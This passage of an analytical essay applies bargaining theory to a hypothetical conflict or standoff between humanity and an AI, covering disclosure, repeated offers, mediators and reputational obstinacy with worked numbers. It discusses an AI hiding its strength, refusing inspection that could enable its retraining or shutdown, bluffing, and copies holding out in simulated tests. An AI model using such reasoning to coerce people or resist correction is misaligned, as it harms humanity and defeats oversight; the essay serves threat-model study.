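Humanity has the same problem with its own secrets when the AI makes the demand. If humanity proved that it had strong hidden defences, the AI would leave it only what it could get by fighting. Sobel finds that a defendant in this position never volunteers his evidence if doing so costs him anything. The AI therefore can't take humanity's silence about its defences as a sign of weakness.

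Highly capable AI systems might be much better than people at proving things about themselves. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers why they might still fight. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities.) The essay is part of a series that Clifton wrote with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni in 2022. It is mostly about conflicts between AI systems, but several of its arguments also apply to a conflict with humanity.

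An AI may be unable to prove how strong it is or how willing it is to fight. It could show that it can break into a power grid, but a weak AI might be able to do that too. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that, in several earlier papers, unravelling fails because some types have no evidence that distinguishes them from the others. Clifton writes that the only way to learn how willing a very complex AI is to fight might be to run expensive simulations of it.

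Silence is also hard to interpret if humanity does not know whether the AI has any proof to offer. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives this as a common reason why unravelling fails, since a party that lacks evidence usually cannot prove that it lacks it. Suppose q is 0.6 and 60% of strong AIs can prove their strength. Those AIs demand 0.7 and humanity accepts. The share of strong AIs among the silent ones falls to 0.375, which is below the threshold, so the remaining strong AIs go back to signalling through risky demands. The overall chance of war is 12%. If no AI could prove anything, strong and weak AIs could pool, and there would be no war.

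This fits a warning in Clifton's essay that small improvements in the ability to disclose information could make conflict worse, even if perfect disclosure would prevent it. But the example depends on pooling. If strong and weak AIs never pool, partial proof reduces the chance of war from 30% with no proof to 12%.

Disclosure costs may also keep a strong AI from offering proof. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that a cost stops unravelling only if it outweighs the benefit of disclosing. When q is below one half, a strong AI can already average 0.6 by making a risky demand, so proof that brought it 0.7 would add only 0.1. At q = 0.9, pooling gives it 0.68, so any cost above 0.02 would be enough to keep it silent.

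The largest drawback of offering proof might be what else it reveals. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which one country does not know whether its rival's army is strong or weak. The rival also has a weak point in one of two places. The first country would lose more from a surprise attack on the wrong place than it could gain from hitting the right one, so it will not attack while it has to guess. Inspectors could establish how strong the rival's army is, but they would also discover the weak point. A strong rival therefore refuses inspection, and if the first country thinks strength is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer that leads to war. An AI that let researchers examine it closely could likewise show them how to retrain it or shut it down.

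DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which a party reveals its secret only if the other has committed to a particular agreement. The rival could let inspectors in once the first country had bound itself not to exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that if both parties can make such commitments and disclosures, there is always an equilibrium without wasteful conflict. Clifton suggests that two AI systems could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the bargain requires.

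Humanity could not do its part of this. A government has no source code that an AI could read to learn its intentions and check that a promise is binding, and people who have learned about a weak point cannot reliably forget it. Humanity might be able to send another AI system to inspect the AI and erase that system once it has reported the AI's strength, but both sides would have to trust the inspector.

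Timing could also be an obstacle. Clifton expects that early AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can build successors that are easier to inspect, and that systems able to build such successors may not want to fall behind while building them.

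## Repeated offers, mediators and the limits of any procedure

When the negotiation allowed only a single, final proposal, war sometimes followed because humanity gambled on a low offer, or because a strong AI had to risk a refusal to be believed. Real negotiators can usually try again. If humanity could answer a refusal with a better offer, a strong AI might never need to fight. The risk of war would then come from the one-offer rule rather than from the AI's private information.

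### Why an uninformed side cannot hold out

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase considered how the US government might sell federal land. As the only seller, it could set a high price and sell to the buyers willing to pay the most. But it would then want to cut the price for the rest, and buyers who expected the cut would wait for it. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky 2024) describes such a seller as competing with its own future selves. The Coase conjecture is that as the time between offers shrinks, the uninformed side's first offer approaches what the most demanding type of the informed side would accept, and almost every type accepts it at once.

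The same reasoning applies to a war in which the two sides keep talking. Suppose humanity makes an offer before each round of fighting, and each round has a probability h of deciding the war, whichever type the AI is. Losses build up gradually, so they still average 0.1 for each side in a war fought to the end.

Let q be 0.4. If the AI refuses humanity's first offer, humanity concludes that it is strong and offers 0.5 before the next round. A weak AI can foresee this. If it refuses and fights one round, it gets its war payoff of 0.3 with probability h and the better offer otherwise:

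0.3h + 0.5(1 − h) = 0.5 − 0.2h

Humanity's first offer has to be at least this high for a weak AI to accept it.

| Chance that one round decides the war (h) | Humanity's first offer | Chance that fighting decides the outcome | Humanity's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single final offer) | 0.30 | 40% | 0.540 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.520 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 4% | 0.504 |
| 0.01 | 0.498 | 0.4% | 0.500 |

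Humanity would do better if it could commit to offering 0.3 and never improving on it. But once the AI has refused, humanity expects only 0.3 from continuing the war and 0.5 from making a better offer, so its threat to hold out is not credible. Frequent offers nearly eliminate the danger of a decisive war, but they also give a weak AI almost the whole information rent.

When q is lower, or when there are many types of AI, humanity might try to raise its offer in many small steps. Wolitzky explains why this fails too. If humanity fits many rounds into a short time, in some of those rounds hardly any AIs will accept. Humanity could skip such a round and go straight to its next offer. It would then settle with all the remaining AIs slightly sooner and give slightly more only to the few that would have accepted the skipped offer. When rounds are short, the gain is larger than the loss, so humanity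 keeps speeding up until it concedes almost immediately.

Letting the AI make proposals too should make little difference, because it already does as well as it can by waiting, provided humanity doesn't take its silence as a sign of weakness.

### When better offers do not bring peace

The argument assumes that a deal lasts once the AI accepts it. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, considers a government that can reduce its offer to a rebel group after the group reveals its type by accepting. In the running example, a weak AI that accepted 0.48 would show that it was weak, and humanity could then cut its share to 0.3. A weak AI that expected this would refuse every offer that a strong AI would refuse, so humanity could no longer tell them apart by making offers. Fearon uses this to explain why the two sides in nearly all wars fight for long periods without exchanging serious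 offers. An AI that still runs on its developer's computers has particular reason to worry, since the developer could change the terms at any time.

The argument also assumes that the AI keeps negotiating. Wolitzky describes a result by Simon Board and Marek Pycia, who let the informed party leave at any time for an outside alternative. Applied to war, their reasoning is that humanity never offers more than the most demanding AI still negotiating would need. That AI gains nothing by staying, so it should already have left to fight. The same is then true of the next most demanding AI, and so on. Every AI that refuses the first offer therefore goes straight to war, and being able to make further offers doesn't help humanity. The Coase conjecture thus fits a slow war with continuing talks better than a crisis in which either side could launch an all-out attack.

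Even in a slow war, delay can return when the AI's private information is about who would win. In the running example, humanity would concede up to 0.5 + 0.2q rather than fight an AI of unknown type. This is always at least the 0.5 that a strong AI requires, so humanity does no worse by offering every AI 0.5 than by fighting.

Now suppose war costs each side only 0.05. A strong AI requires 0.55. Humanity would concede 0.65 to avoid fighting a strong AI but only 0.45 to avoid fighting a weak one. If q is 0.25, humanity would concede at most the average, 0.5, to an AI of unknown type, so it would rather fight than offer 0.55. It can offer 0.55 only after enough weak AIs have settled for less.

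Weak AIs will settle for less only if waiting is dangerous. Suppose humanity gives at most 0.45 in any deal that only weak AIs would accept. A weak AI prefers 0.45 now to 0.55 later only if there is at least an even chance that fighting will decide the war in the meantime. Faster offers can't shorten the wait for the better deal, because weak AIs settle only when that wait is dangerous enough.

*Bargaining with Interdependent Values* (Deneckere and Liang, 2006) analyses a buyer who makes repeated offers to a seller who knows the quality of the goods. When the buyer would lose money on average by paying the price that a seller of the best goods needs, short bursts of agreement alternate with long periods in which almost nobody settles. The result can even be less efficient than if the buyer had made only one offer.

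Real negotiations also involve more delay than the conjecture predicts. Wolitzky reports that data on offers and counteroffers, including those made on eBay, show considerable delay and disagreement, and that bargainers often propose to split the difference. Laboratory experiments give little evidence that people bargain as the theory predicts. Since people would make humanity's offers, it is probably too optimistic to expect near-instant agreement.

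### Counteroffers and patience

In an influential model by the political scientist Robert Powell, states can make counteroffers but never do. The side that wants to change the status quo either accepts the first offer or goes to war. Leventoğlu and Tarar, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (2008), traced this to a minor rule in the model that lets a state start a war only when it is responding to an offer. A state making its own proposal has no immediate threat to back it and cannot hope to get more than its war payoff, so it might as well fight straight away.

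Leventoğlu and Tarar allowed both sides to start a war in any round. The dissatisfied side could now make a demand and threaten to fight if the other side refused, which gave it a reason to keep negotiating.

In the earlier example, each side has an even chance of winning and only the AI knows whether war would cost it 0.1 or 0.3. Suppose the AI currently has 0.1 of the prize. An AI with the lower cost expects 0.4 from war. If it refuses a poor offer and waits one round, it keeps 0.1 for now and can then demand 0.6, which humanity will accept. In the model, it prefers waiting to fighting if it values a payoff in the next round at least 60% as much as the same payoff now. If that figure is 90%, and humanity is at least as patient, humanity opens with an offer of 0.55. Both types accept, so there is no war.

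If humanity could make a single final offer, it could ensure peace by conceding 0.4. Because the AI can wait and make a demand, humanity must instead concede 0.55.

The change in the rules makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Leventoğlu and Tarar find that equilibria with a risk of war exist at every level of patience, and that only these exist when the dissatisfied side is very impatient. They think a patient side would probably avoid war, because even a tiny expected gain from further talks would make a sufficiently patient side wait. Their argument is about which equilibrium the parties would expect, and neither the peaceful kind nor the kind with a risk of war is always better for both sides.

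Leventoğlu and Tarar's main historical example is the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and demanded the whole French Congo in return for accepting French control of Morocco. After several rounds of offers, Germany settled for much less, and nobody fought. The six-nation talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, which began in 2003, also went through several offers before an agreement in February 2007. These cases show that a refusal need not start a war. They are weaker evidence that patience was the reason, since Leventoğlu and Tarar do not measure how patient the governments were.

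### Learning from the battlefield

Fighting can reveal an opponent's type, just as a refusal can. In *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004), Powell treats war as a series of rounds, any of which may be decisive or may leave both sides able to negotiate again, with information from the fighting that talking could not have given them.

Humanity can learn about the AI's strength from battles because a weak AI can't choose to win them the way it can choose to bluff in talks. Suppose a strong AI wins each battle with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.4, and q starts at 0.4. If the AI wins the first battle, q rises to 0.5, the point at which humanity stops gambling on a low offer in the running example. If the AI loses, q falls to about 0.31.

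Humanity learns much less from battles when the AI's secret is how much it would suffer in a long war. An AI that would suffer greatly may win just as many battles as one that would not, so humanity has to judge this from the offers the AI refuses. Fighting also doesn't remove the original gamble. Leventoğlu and Tarar point out that only one side makes offers in Powell's 2004 model, and that side may still begin with an offer so low that the other prefers to fight.

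An AI could win or lose a battle for reasons that have little to do with its overall strength. It might keep its best methods for later, as Japan hid its plans before the 1904 war. If one surprise attack on power grids or command networks could decide the war, h would be close to 1, and there would be no later round in which to use what the first round revealed.

### Whether humanity can afford to wait

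Patience depends on what happens between offers. Leventoğlu and Tarar write that a state might be unwilling to wait if its leader expects to lose power soon, if communication is slow, or if its opponent is mobilising or finding allies. Each of these conditions has a plausible counterpart in a conflict with AI. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months resembles the leader who expects to lose power. If human officials take a week to consider a proposal, a fast AI may see that week as a very long delay.

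An AI that grows stronger during the talks creates a more serious problem. Suppose humanity knows that the AI is strong, and that the AI's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 to 0.85 before humanity can make another offer. The AI would then accept no less than 0.75, leaving humanity 0.25. Humanity expects 0.3 from fighting now, so it would rather fight than wait. Humanity prefers fighting to waiting whenever the AI's chance is about to rise by more than 0.2, the total cost of war, even if humanity can make all the later offers. Humanity could still settle immediately, but only if the AI could promise not to demand more once it was stronger. This is the commitment problem, and it can arise even when humanity knows how strong the AI is.

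When the AI's strength is constant, a refusal suggests that it is already strong, but if its strength is growing, even at a slower pace, a weak AI might also refuse because it will get better terms next month. Humanity therefore learns less from each refusal and has to concede more after it.

Growth can also create a deadline. If humanity expects to lose control of the AI on a certain date, its last offer before then is effectively a final offer, and the calculations for a single offer apply again. Wolitzky notes that in several bargaining models with deadlines, the chance of agreement can jump just before the deadline. Negotiators who expect this may achieve little in the earlier rounds.

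### What every procedure has in common

These models differ in who makes offers, how often, and when a party may attack, and no one knows which rules would govern a real crisis. Fey and Ramsay use a result called the revelation principle to avoid choosing among them.

A mediator can replace any procedure, however complicated, in which both sides follow their best strategies. The mediator asks the AI its type, carries out the strategy that type would have used, and announces the result. A weak AI gains nothing by lying to the mediator, because otherwise it could have gained in the original procedure by acting as a strong AI would, and it was already following its best strategy there. Every equilibrium of every procedure therefore has the same outcome as some procedure in which the AI reports its type and does best by telling the truth. If no truthful procedure can guarantee peace, no other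 procedure can either.

Jeffrey Banks had used this approach in 1990 for the case where only one side has private information. He proved that under any procedure, an informed side that expects more from war gets peace terms at least as good as one that expects less, and runs at least as great a risk of war.

No procedure can direct the risk of war mainly at weak AIs, which would often be the safer ones to fight. Suppose a procedure exposed weak AIs to more war than strong ones. It would have to give weak AIs better terms in return, or they would behave like strong AIs. But a strong AI loses less by fighting, so it would find the combination of more risk and better terms even more attractive. It would then behave like a weak AI, and the procedure would no longer expose weak AIs to more war than strong ones.

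Fey and Ramsay show that only part of this holds when both sides have secrets. A stronger country still never does worse overall than a weaker one, but the terms it gets in a peaceful settlement need not be better.

Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, go further and argue that for any outcome of a complex negotiation, some take-it-or-leave-it offer would produce the same risk of war and the same division of benefits. The offer of 0.55 in the example with counteroffers fits this claim. Humanity could have made the same offer as an ultimatum, but it would have had no reason to be so generous if the AI couldn't make counteroffers. The result can't apply unchanged to the running example, because half of all strong AIs end up at war when the AI makes the demand there, whereas any fixed offer leads either all or none of them to fight.

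### When a peaceful procedure exists

If the AI's only secret is its cost of war, at least one procedure always avoids war. An arbitrator could propose dividing the prize in proportion to each side's known chance of winning. In the example with even chances, each side would get half, which is more than it expects from war.

If a procedure is certain to avoid war, the arbitrator can't reward an AI for being more willing to fight. Every type of AI must expect the same terms, because a type that expected worse terms would imitate one that expected better terms. Fey and Ramsay conclude that a country can profit from its determination only by running a risk of war.

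The difficulty is greater when the secret is about who would win. Fey and Ramsay illustrate uncertainty about determination with Britain in the 1930s, which was fairly well informed about German arms but unsure how far Hitler would go. By contrast, before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight but did not know how well it would respond to a surprise attack on two fronts.

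For a one-sided secret about strength, the condition for peace takes only a few steps to derive. All types of AI must again receive the same share, x. A strong AI accepts only if x is at least its chance of winning minus its cost of war. Humanity learns nothing about the AI from a share that is the same for every type, so it accepts only if x is no more than the average AI's chance of winning plus humanity's own cost of war. Both can be true only if

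strong AI's chance of winning − average AI's chance of winning ≤ total cost of war

This agrees with Fey and Ramsay's theorem. With secrets on both sides, they compare the total cost of war with a critical value: the chance of winning that one country's strongest type expects, minus the chance of losing that the other country's strongest type expects. If humanity has no secrets, it has only one type, and its expected chance of losing is the average AI's chance of winning. The same condition determines whether humanity can offer every AI what a strong one requires and do no worse than by fighting, so it marks the point at which long delays return in Deneckere and Liang's analysis.

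In the running example, the average AI wins with probability 0.4 + 0.2q, so the difference on the left is 0.2(1 − q). This never exceeds the total cost of 0.2, so a peaceful procedure exists for every q. If war costs each side 0.05, the total is 0.1 and the condition fails whenever q is below 0.5. At q = 0.25, for example, a strong AI insists on at least 0.55, but humanity will concede no more than 0.5.

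The table combines the condition with the earlier results for a party that can dictate the rules.

| Chance that the AI is strong (q) | War costs each side 0.1 | War costs each side 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Peace is possible, but a side that dictated the rules would risk war | No procedure guarantees peace |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | Peace, even if one side dictates the rules | Peace is possible, but a side that dictated the rules would risk war |
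| Above 2/3 | Peace, even if one side dictates the rules | Peace, even if one side dictates the rules |

The risk of war comes from one side's power to dictate the rules when war costs each side 0.1, but from the one-sided information itself when war costs each side 0.05 and q is below one half. The same distinction applies when strength can take many values. In the earlier example based on Gibilisco and colleagues, a final offer to an informed AI led to war a third of the time. The strongest AI's chance of winning was 0.15 above the average, which is less than the total cost of war, 0.2, so a different procedure could have avoided all those wars.

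A mediator could therefore help. Leventoğlu and Tarar suggest that third parties encourage counteroffers, shorten the time between rounds, and promote agreements that give each side some of the benefit of avoiding war. But where the condition fails, a mediator who only passes messages and proposes terms can't guarantee peace. A mediator who can reliably inspect the AI might, because inspection would remove some of the private information.

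A third party could also pay the two sides to settle. Fey and Ramsay show that the smallest sufficient payment equals the amount by which the condition fails, which is 0.05 when war costs each side 0.05 and q is 0.25. States can sometimes get such a payment from a superpower or an international organisation. If all of humanity is one of the parties, there may be no third party to provide it, except perhaps other AI systems with resources of their own.

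Humanity's transparency makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose war again costs each side 0.1, but humanity has secret defences that are equally likely to be good or poor. Good defences lower either type of AI's chance of winning by 0.1, and poor ones raise it by 0.1. A strong AI still expects to win with probability 0.6. But if humanity knows its defences are good, it expects an AI of unknown type to win with probability only 0.3 + 0.2q. The difference between these two probabilities is 0.3 − 0.2q, which exceeds the total cost of war whenever q is below one half, so no peaceful procedure exists for those values. Without the secret defences, one exists for every value of q.

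## A standoff in which each side waits for the other to give in

We have assumed so far that humanity doesn't know how much the AI would get from a war, but knows that the AI would accept any better deal. Humanity might also be unsure whether the AI can compromise at all. Game theorists call a party obstinate if it always demands a fixed share of the prize and refuses anything less. An ordinary party would rather settle for less than wait forever, but it may gain by pretending to be obstinate until its opponent gives in.

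A standoff can happen without fighting. Suppose an AI holds computers that humanity wants back, while humanity controls the electricity that the AI needs. Waiting harms both, because a deal next year is worth less to each than the same deal today.

### A small chance that the AI is obstinate

Roger Myerson analysed the one-sided case in a 1991 textbook. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) describes his model, in which two patient parties take turns making offers. One of them, here the AI, has a small chance of being obstinate, and everyone knows that humanity is ordinary. Myerson showed that the AI gets almost the whole share that an obstinate AI would demand, even if it is ordinary and even if waiting harms it more than it harms humanity.

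Humanity will hold out only if it thinks the AI is fairly likely to give in soon, and each time the AI doesn't, humanity has more reason to think it is obstinate. Suppose humanity starts by putting the chance that the AI is obstinate at one in a thousand, and waits another week only if it sees at least an even chance that the AI will give in during that week. Each week of waiting in vain then at least doubles that first estimate. After nine weeks the estimate is above one half, so humanity stops waiting and accepts the AI's demand. If humanity had started at one in a million, it could have waited only ten weeks longer.

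Humanity does not wait even that long if both sides can make offers quickly. Shortly before giving up, humanity would keep waiting only if it expected the AI to give in very soon. The same would be true in each shorter stretch of time that remained. These expectations would soon use up the probability that the AI is ordinary, so humanity gives in almost immediately. Fanning and Wolitzky call this a reputational version of the Coase conjecture.

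### When either side may be obstinate

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, allow both sides to be obstinate. In their model, the AI demands a share a and humanity demands a share h, which add up to more than 1. Each ordinary party then decides how long to wait before accepting what the other's demand leaves, which economists call a war of attrition.

Abreu and Gul prove that many different negotiations reduce to this waiting game if both sides can make offers frequently. A party that changes its demand reveals that it is ordinary, and by Myerson's argument it must then concede almost at once. The other rules of the negotiation therefore matter little.

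By waiting, humanity delays receiving 1 − a. If r<sub>H</sub> is the rate at which humanity discounts the future, this delay costs it r<sub>H</sub>(1 − a) per unit of time. If the AI gives in, humanity gets h instead of 1 − a, a gain of a + h − 1. In equilibrium, the AI gives in at exactly the rate that leaves humanity indifferent between waiting and conceding:

λ<sub>A</sub> = r<sub>H</sub>(1 − a) / (a + h − 1)

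By the same reasoning, humanity gives in at the rate

λ<sub>H</sub> = r<sub>A</sub>(1 − h) / (a + h − 1)

Only ordinary parties ever give in, so each side looks more obstinate the longer it holds out. If the AI is obstinate with probability z<sub>A</sub> at the start and does not concede immediately, its obstinacy would become certain at time

T<sub>A</sub> = −ln z<sub>A</sub> / λ<sub>A</sub>

and humanity's at T<sub>H</sub> = −ln z<sub>H</sub> / λ<sub>H</sub>.

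Both sides' obstinacy must become certain at the same moment. Suppose the AI's became certain first. An ordinary humanity would then concede. An ordinary AI would foresee this and stop giving in shortly beforehand, so humanity would no longer be indifferent about waiting. The side whose obstinacy would take longer to become certain must therefore concede at the very start with some probability. If it does not concede then, it looks more obstinate than before, by just enough that both sides' obstinacy becomes certain at the same time.

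### An example

Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 0.1 by fighting it, so each expects 0.4 from war. Each demands 0.6, which leaves the other exactly 0.4. Both discount the future at 5% a month, so each gives in at a rate of 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.2, or 10% a month. Humanity believes the AI is obstinate with probability 0.1, and the AI believes humanity is obstinate with probability 0.01.

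The AI's obstinacy would become certain after about 23 months and humanity's after about 46, so humanity has to concede at the start with some probability F. The two sides give in at the same rate, so humanity can catch up only if its chance of being obstinate rises to 0.1 when it does not concede. By Bayes' rule, that chance becomes 0.01/(1 − F). Setting this equal to 0.1 gives

F = 1 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.9

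The table shows what happens as the AI becomes more certain that humanity is ordinary. The payoffs are for ordinary parties, and the last row shows the limit as humanity becomes fully transparent.

| Chance that humanity is obstinate | Chance that humanity gives in at once | AI's average payoff | Humanity's average payoff | Chance of permanent deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1% |
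| 0.05 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.598 | 0.40 | 0.01% |
| 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0% |

Transparency makes a deadlock less likely, because a deadlock is permanent only if both sides are obstinate. It also shortens the standoff, but the AI gets all of the gain. Humanity averages 0.40 in every row. It could do better only by seeming more obstinate than the AI. If the AI thought humanity had a 0.2 probability of being obstinate, the AI would give in at the start half the time, and humanity would average 0.50.

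Humanity could also avoid conceding first if it were patient enough relative to the AI. With these demands and probabilities, the AI would have to concede first if it discounted the future more than twice as fast as humanity. An AI facing early replacement might discount the future that fast.

Laboratory experiments support part of this theory. In one that Fanning and Wolitzky describe, people bargained with either another person or a computer that never changed its demand, without knowing which. These people copied the computer's demands more often than people who knew they faced a human did. But many still asked for an even split, and agreements took longer than Abreu and Gul's model predicts. Wolitzky also notes that in wage negotiations with unions, the two sides compromise more often than such models predict, and one side rarely concedes completely.

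### Choosing how much to demand

A party that demands less is in a stronger position, because its opponent gives up less by conceding. In a variant that Kambe published in 1999, both sides choose their demands, and each may then become committed to its own. Fanning and Wolitzky report that the two sides choose demands that add up to 1 and leave them equally strong, so they agree at once.

If both are equally patient, this condition gives the AI a share of

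ln z<sub>H</sub> / (ln z<sub>A</sub> + ln z<sub>H</sub>)

In this standoff, transparency does worsen humanity's terms. When both sides have a 0.1 chance of becoming committed, each gets half. If humanity's chance falls to 0.01 while the AI's stays at 0.1, the AI gets two thirds, and if humanity's falls to 0.001, the AI gets three quarters.

Because of the logarithms, a tenfold difference matters much less when both chances are tiny. If the AI's chance were one in a million and humanity's one in ten million, the AI would get only 54% of the prize. As both chances approach zero at the same rate, the split comes to depend only on patience, and equally patient sides divide the prize evenly. Humanity's problem is therefore that the AI might be able to rule out almost completely that humanity is obstinate, while humanity could not do the same for the AI.

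These results assume that each side correctly anticipates the other's strategy. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining With Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, asks how much a party can guarantee itself when it knows only that its opponent is rational. A party with a 1 in 10 chance of becoming committed can guarantee itself 30% of the prize, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance can guarantee itself 13%. It does this by first demanding that share and then raising its demand to make up for any delay. The AI's guarantee in the example is thus about half of the 0.58 it gets in equilibrium. As humanity's chance of becoming committed approaches zero, so does the share it can guarantee itself.

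### When only the AI knows how patient it is

*One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015) models bargaining in which each side has a small chance of being obstinate, and one side also doesn't know whether the other is patient or impatient. Here, humanity is the side that doesn't know, and the AI is the side whose patience is hidden.

Suppose humanity and a patient AI both discount the future at 5% a month, and an impatient AI discounts it at 15%. Humanity would get about half the prize from an AI it knew to be patient and about three quarters from one it knew to be impatient. Abreu and colleagues find that if obstinate parties are very rare and never change their demands, the two sides agree almost at once and humanity gets only about half. This holds even if nine AIs in ten are impatient.

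The patient type's patience determines the terms because a standoff could last long after an impatient AI would have conceded. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI is impatient, and the AI gives in at a rate of 10% a month. An impatient AI would have conceded by about month 23. But the standoff could last about 138 months if there is a one-in-a-million chance that the AI is obstinate, and about 276 months if the chance is one in a trillion. Humanity would spend most of that time facing the patient type, so that type's patience determines which side is stronger. An impatient AI then gets an information rent, just as a weak AI does when humanity makes the safe offer.

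Delay returns if the AI can stay silent for a while before making its first demand and still be taken for obstinate. When patient AIs are rare enough, a patient AI uses silence to show that it is patient, since waiting harms an impatient one more. Some impatient AIs settle immediately on terms that are better for humanity, while others wait and then make the same demand as a patient AI. Humanity often does better than it would against an AI it knew to be patient, but agreement can take a long time. If patient AIs are common enough, agreement is quick again.

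### When war is better than giving in

A party can gain from seeming obstinate only if its opponent would rather give in than fight. In a model by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, which Fanning and Wolitzky explain, each side can leave the negotiation for an outside alternative. If that alternative is better than an obstinate opponent's terms, neither side gains by pretending to be obstinate, and ordinary parties settle at once, as they would if no one were obstinate.

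In the example, humanity expects 0.4 from war. If obstinate AIs demanded 0.65, humanity would fight any AI it was convinced was obstinate, because giving in would leave it only 0.35. An ordinary AI would therefore stop pretending to be obstinate and settle for about half. But an obstinate AI would still insist on 0.65, so a fully transparent humanity would go to war 10% of the time. If obstinate AIs demanded 0.6, a fully transparent humanity would give in and there would be no war. A slightly higher demand from obstinate AIs therefore gives humanity better terms on average but makes war much more likely.

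The AI's payoff from war may be secret. *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning, 2022) studies a buyer who privately knows both how much a product is worth to her and how good her alternative is. When obstinacy is very rare, there is little delay, but the buyer sometimes takes the alternative even though a deal would have been better overall. The outcome resembles one in which the uninformed seller makes a final offer, within certain limits. If this carries over to war, humanity could again gamble on a low offer, even without a formal ultimatum.

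In another experiment that Fanning and Wolitzky describe, giving people an outside option made them copy aggressive demands less often. But they took the option too readily, so bargaining did not become more efficient.

### When the AI can force an outcome

Ekmekci and Zhang (2025), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, let a party end the standoff by going to court, to an arbitrator or to war. In their model, an obstinate party also has the stronger case, so it wins against an ordinary opponent. Suppose only the AI can force an outcome. An obstinate AI does so at the first opportunity. An ordinary AI can bluff by issuing an ultimatum, and humanity can then yield or fight.

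The power to issue an ultimatum can harm the AI. Each month without an ultimatum is evidence that the AI is not the type that would issue one. There is an opposing effect when ordinary AIs bluff often, because an AI that has not issued an ultimatum is then less likely to be a bluffer. Ekmekci and Zhang find that the power can help an ordinary AI only when the initial probability that the AI is obstinate is in a middle range, and that in some cases it never helps.

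In the example where both sides demand 0.6, suppose an obstinate AI gets an opportunity to force an outcome every five months on average, forcing one lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and a bluffing AI always loses if humanity fights. Ekmekci and Zhang's formulas imply that an ordinary AI gives in at the start about two thirds of the time. If the AI lacked this power, humanity would give in at the start 90% of the time. The power lowers the AI's average payoff from 0.58 to 0.40. The result is almost the same if humanity is fully transparent, because not forcing an outcome makes the AI look less likely to be obstinate, whatever it knows about humanity.

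If the opportunity came only about every fifty months, humanity would learn little from the AI's silence and would still give in at the start about 88% of the time. The result depends on how quickly people would expect a truly obstinate AI to act. An AI with a good excuse for waiting, such as a plan that takes years to prepare, would lose less credibility.

The AI's weaker position does not guarantee peace either. When an ultimatum comes early in this example, humanity fights about half the time, because bluffing would otherwise be worthwhile. Ekmekci and Zhang find that if both sides can often force an outcome, bargaining can remain inefficient even when obstinacy is very rare.

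### Whether training could make an AI obstinate

These models assume that some parties are obstinate, and Fanning and Wolitzky list the origin of such behaviour as an open question. An AI could become obstinate through training, which is how Sheshadri and colleagues gave their models hidden habits. Training an AI to refuse any share below 0.6 seems no harder, though the habit might not survive a long standoff in which giving in would serve the AI's other goals.

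An obstinate AI could be rational. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Deepal Basak in which some bargainers lose from any share below a private minimum, so they never accept less. Other bargainers imitate them. An AI whose goal required at least 60% of the available computing power might also refuse any less, since a smaller share would be useless to it.

Humanity would also have to believe that the AI might be obstinate. The AI could not successfully pretend to be obstinate if its copies usually conceded in simulated standoffs. However, copies that suspected a test could hold out to protect the original's reputation. Developers who still controlled the AI could retrain it instead of meeting its demand, so trained obstinacy matters most once the AI is beyond their control.

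A firm opening demand from the AI would not be enough to make people give in. Fanning and Wolitzky describe earlier work by Wolitzky on parties that act obstinate for a long time but eventually give in. If people think AIs like this are more common than truly obstinate ones, they have reason to keep waiting.

If an AI bargains with many governments at once, conceding to one would show the others that it can concede. *Reputational Spillovers* (2026) finds that a party facing several opponents in this way can be worse off because they all share the same view of it. Separate AI systems with separate reputations might avoid this problem.

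### Whether humanity could make itself unable to concede

Humanity is at a disadvantage in these models because the AI can see that humanity is able to give in. If humanity could not give in, transparency would help it. Suppose a law guaranteed that humanity would never accept less than 0.6. An ordinary AI that understood the law would concede at once. If the AI is obstinate with probability 0.1 and a permanent deadlock is worth nothing, humanity would average 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, instead of 0.40. The law would benefit humanity as long as the probability of an obstinate AI were below one third.

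But the law would raise the chance of permanent deadlock from 0.1% to 10%. It would also have to be public, since a commitment the AI did not know about could not persuade it to concede.

An AI might doubt such a law, because legislatures can repeal laws, and the AI could read how quickly they had done so in earlier emergencies. A treaty ban would be more convincing if many countries had to agree to lift it. Wolitzky's lecture mentions a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford that represents the remaining doubt. Each side makes a demand and then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible and neither side backs down, there is no deal.

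Divided institutions could help or harm humanity. If a concession needs the consent of several legislatures, any of them can block it, and the AI can see this. But a divided humanity may be unable to stop one government or company from making its own deal with the AI. If that deal gave the AI the electricity it needed, the AI would no longer need the others to concede.

Humanity could instead commit only to how it would answer an ultimatum. Ekmekci and Zhang treat a defence alliance as this kind of commitment. It discourages bluffers but also means fighting opponents whose threats are real, so it may increase conflict overall. They find that the alliance can benefit a party that seems unlikely to be obstinate and harms one that already seems likely to be. A transparent humanity would probably be in the first group.

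## A test of nerve against an opponent that can predict your choice

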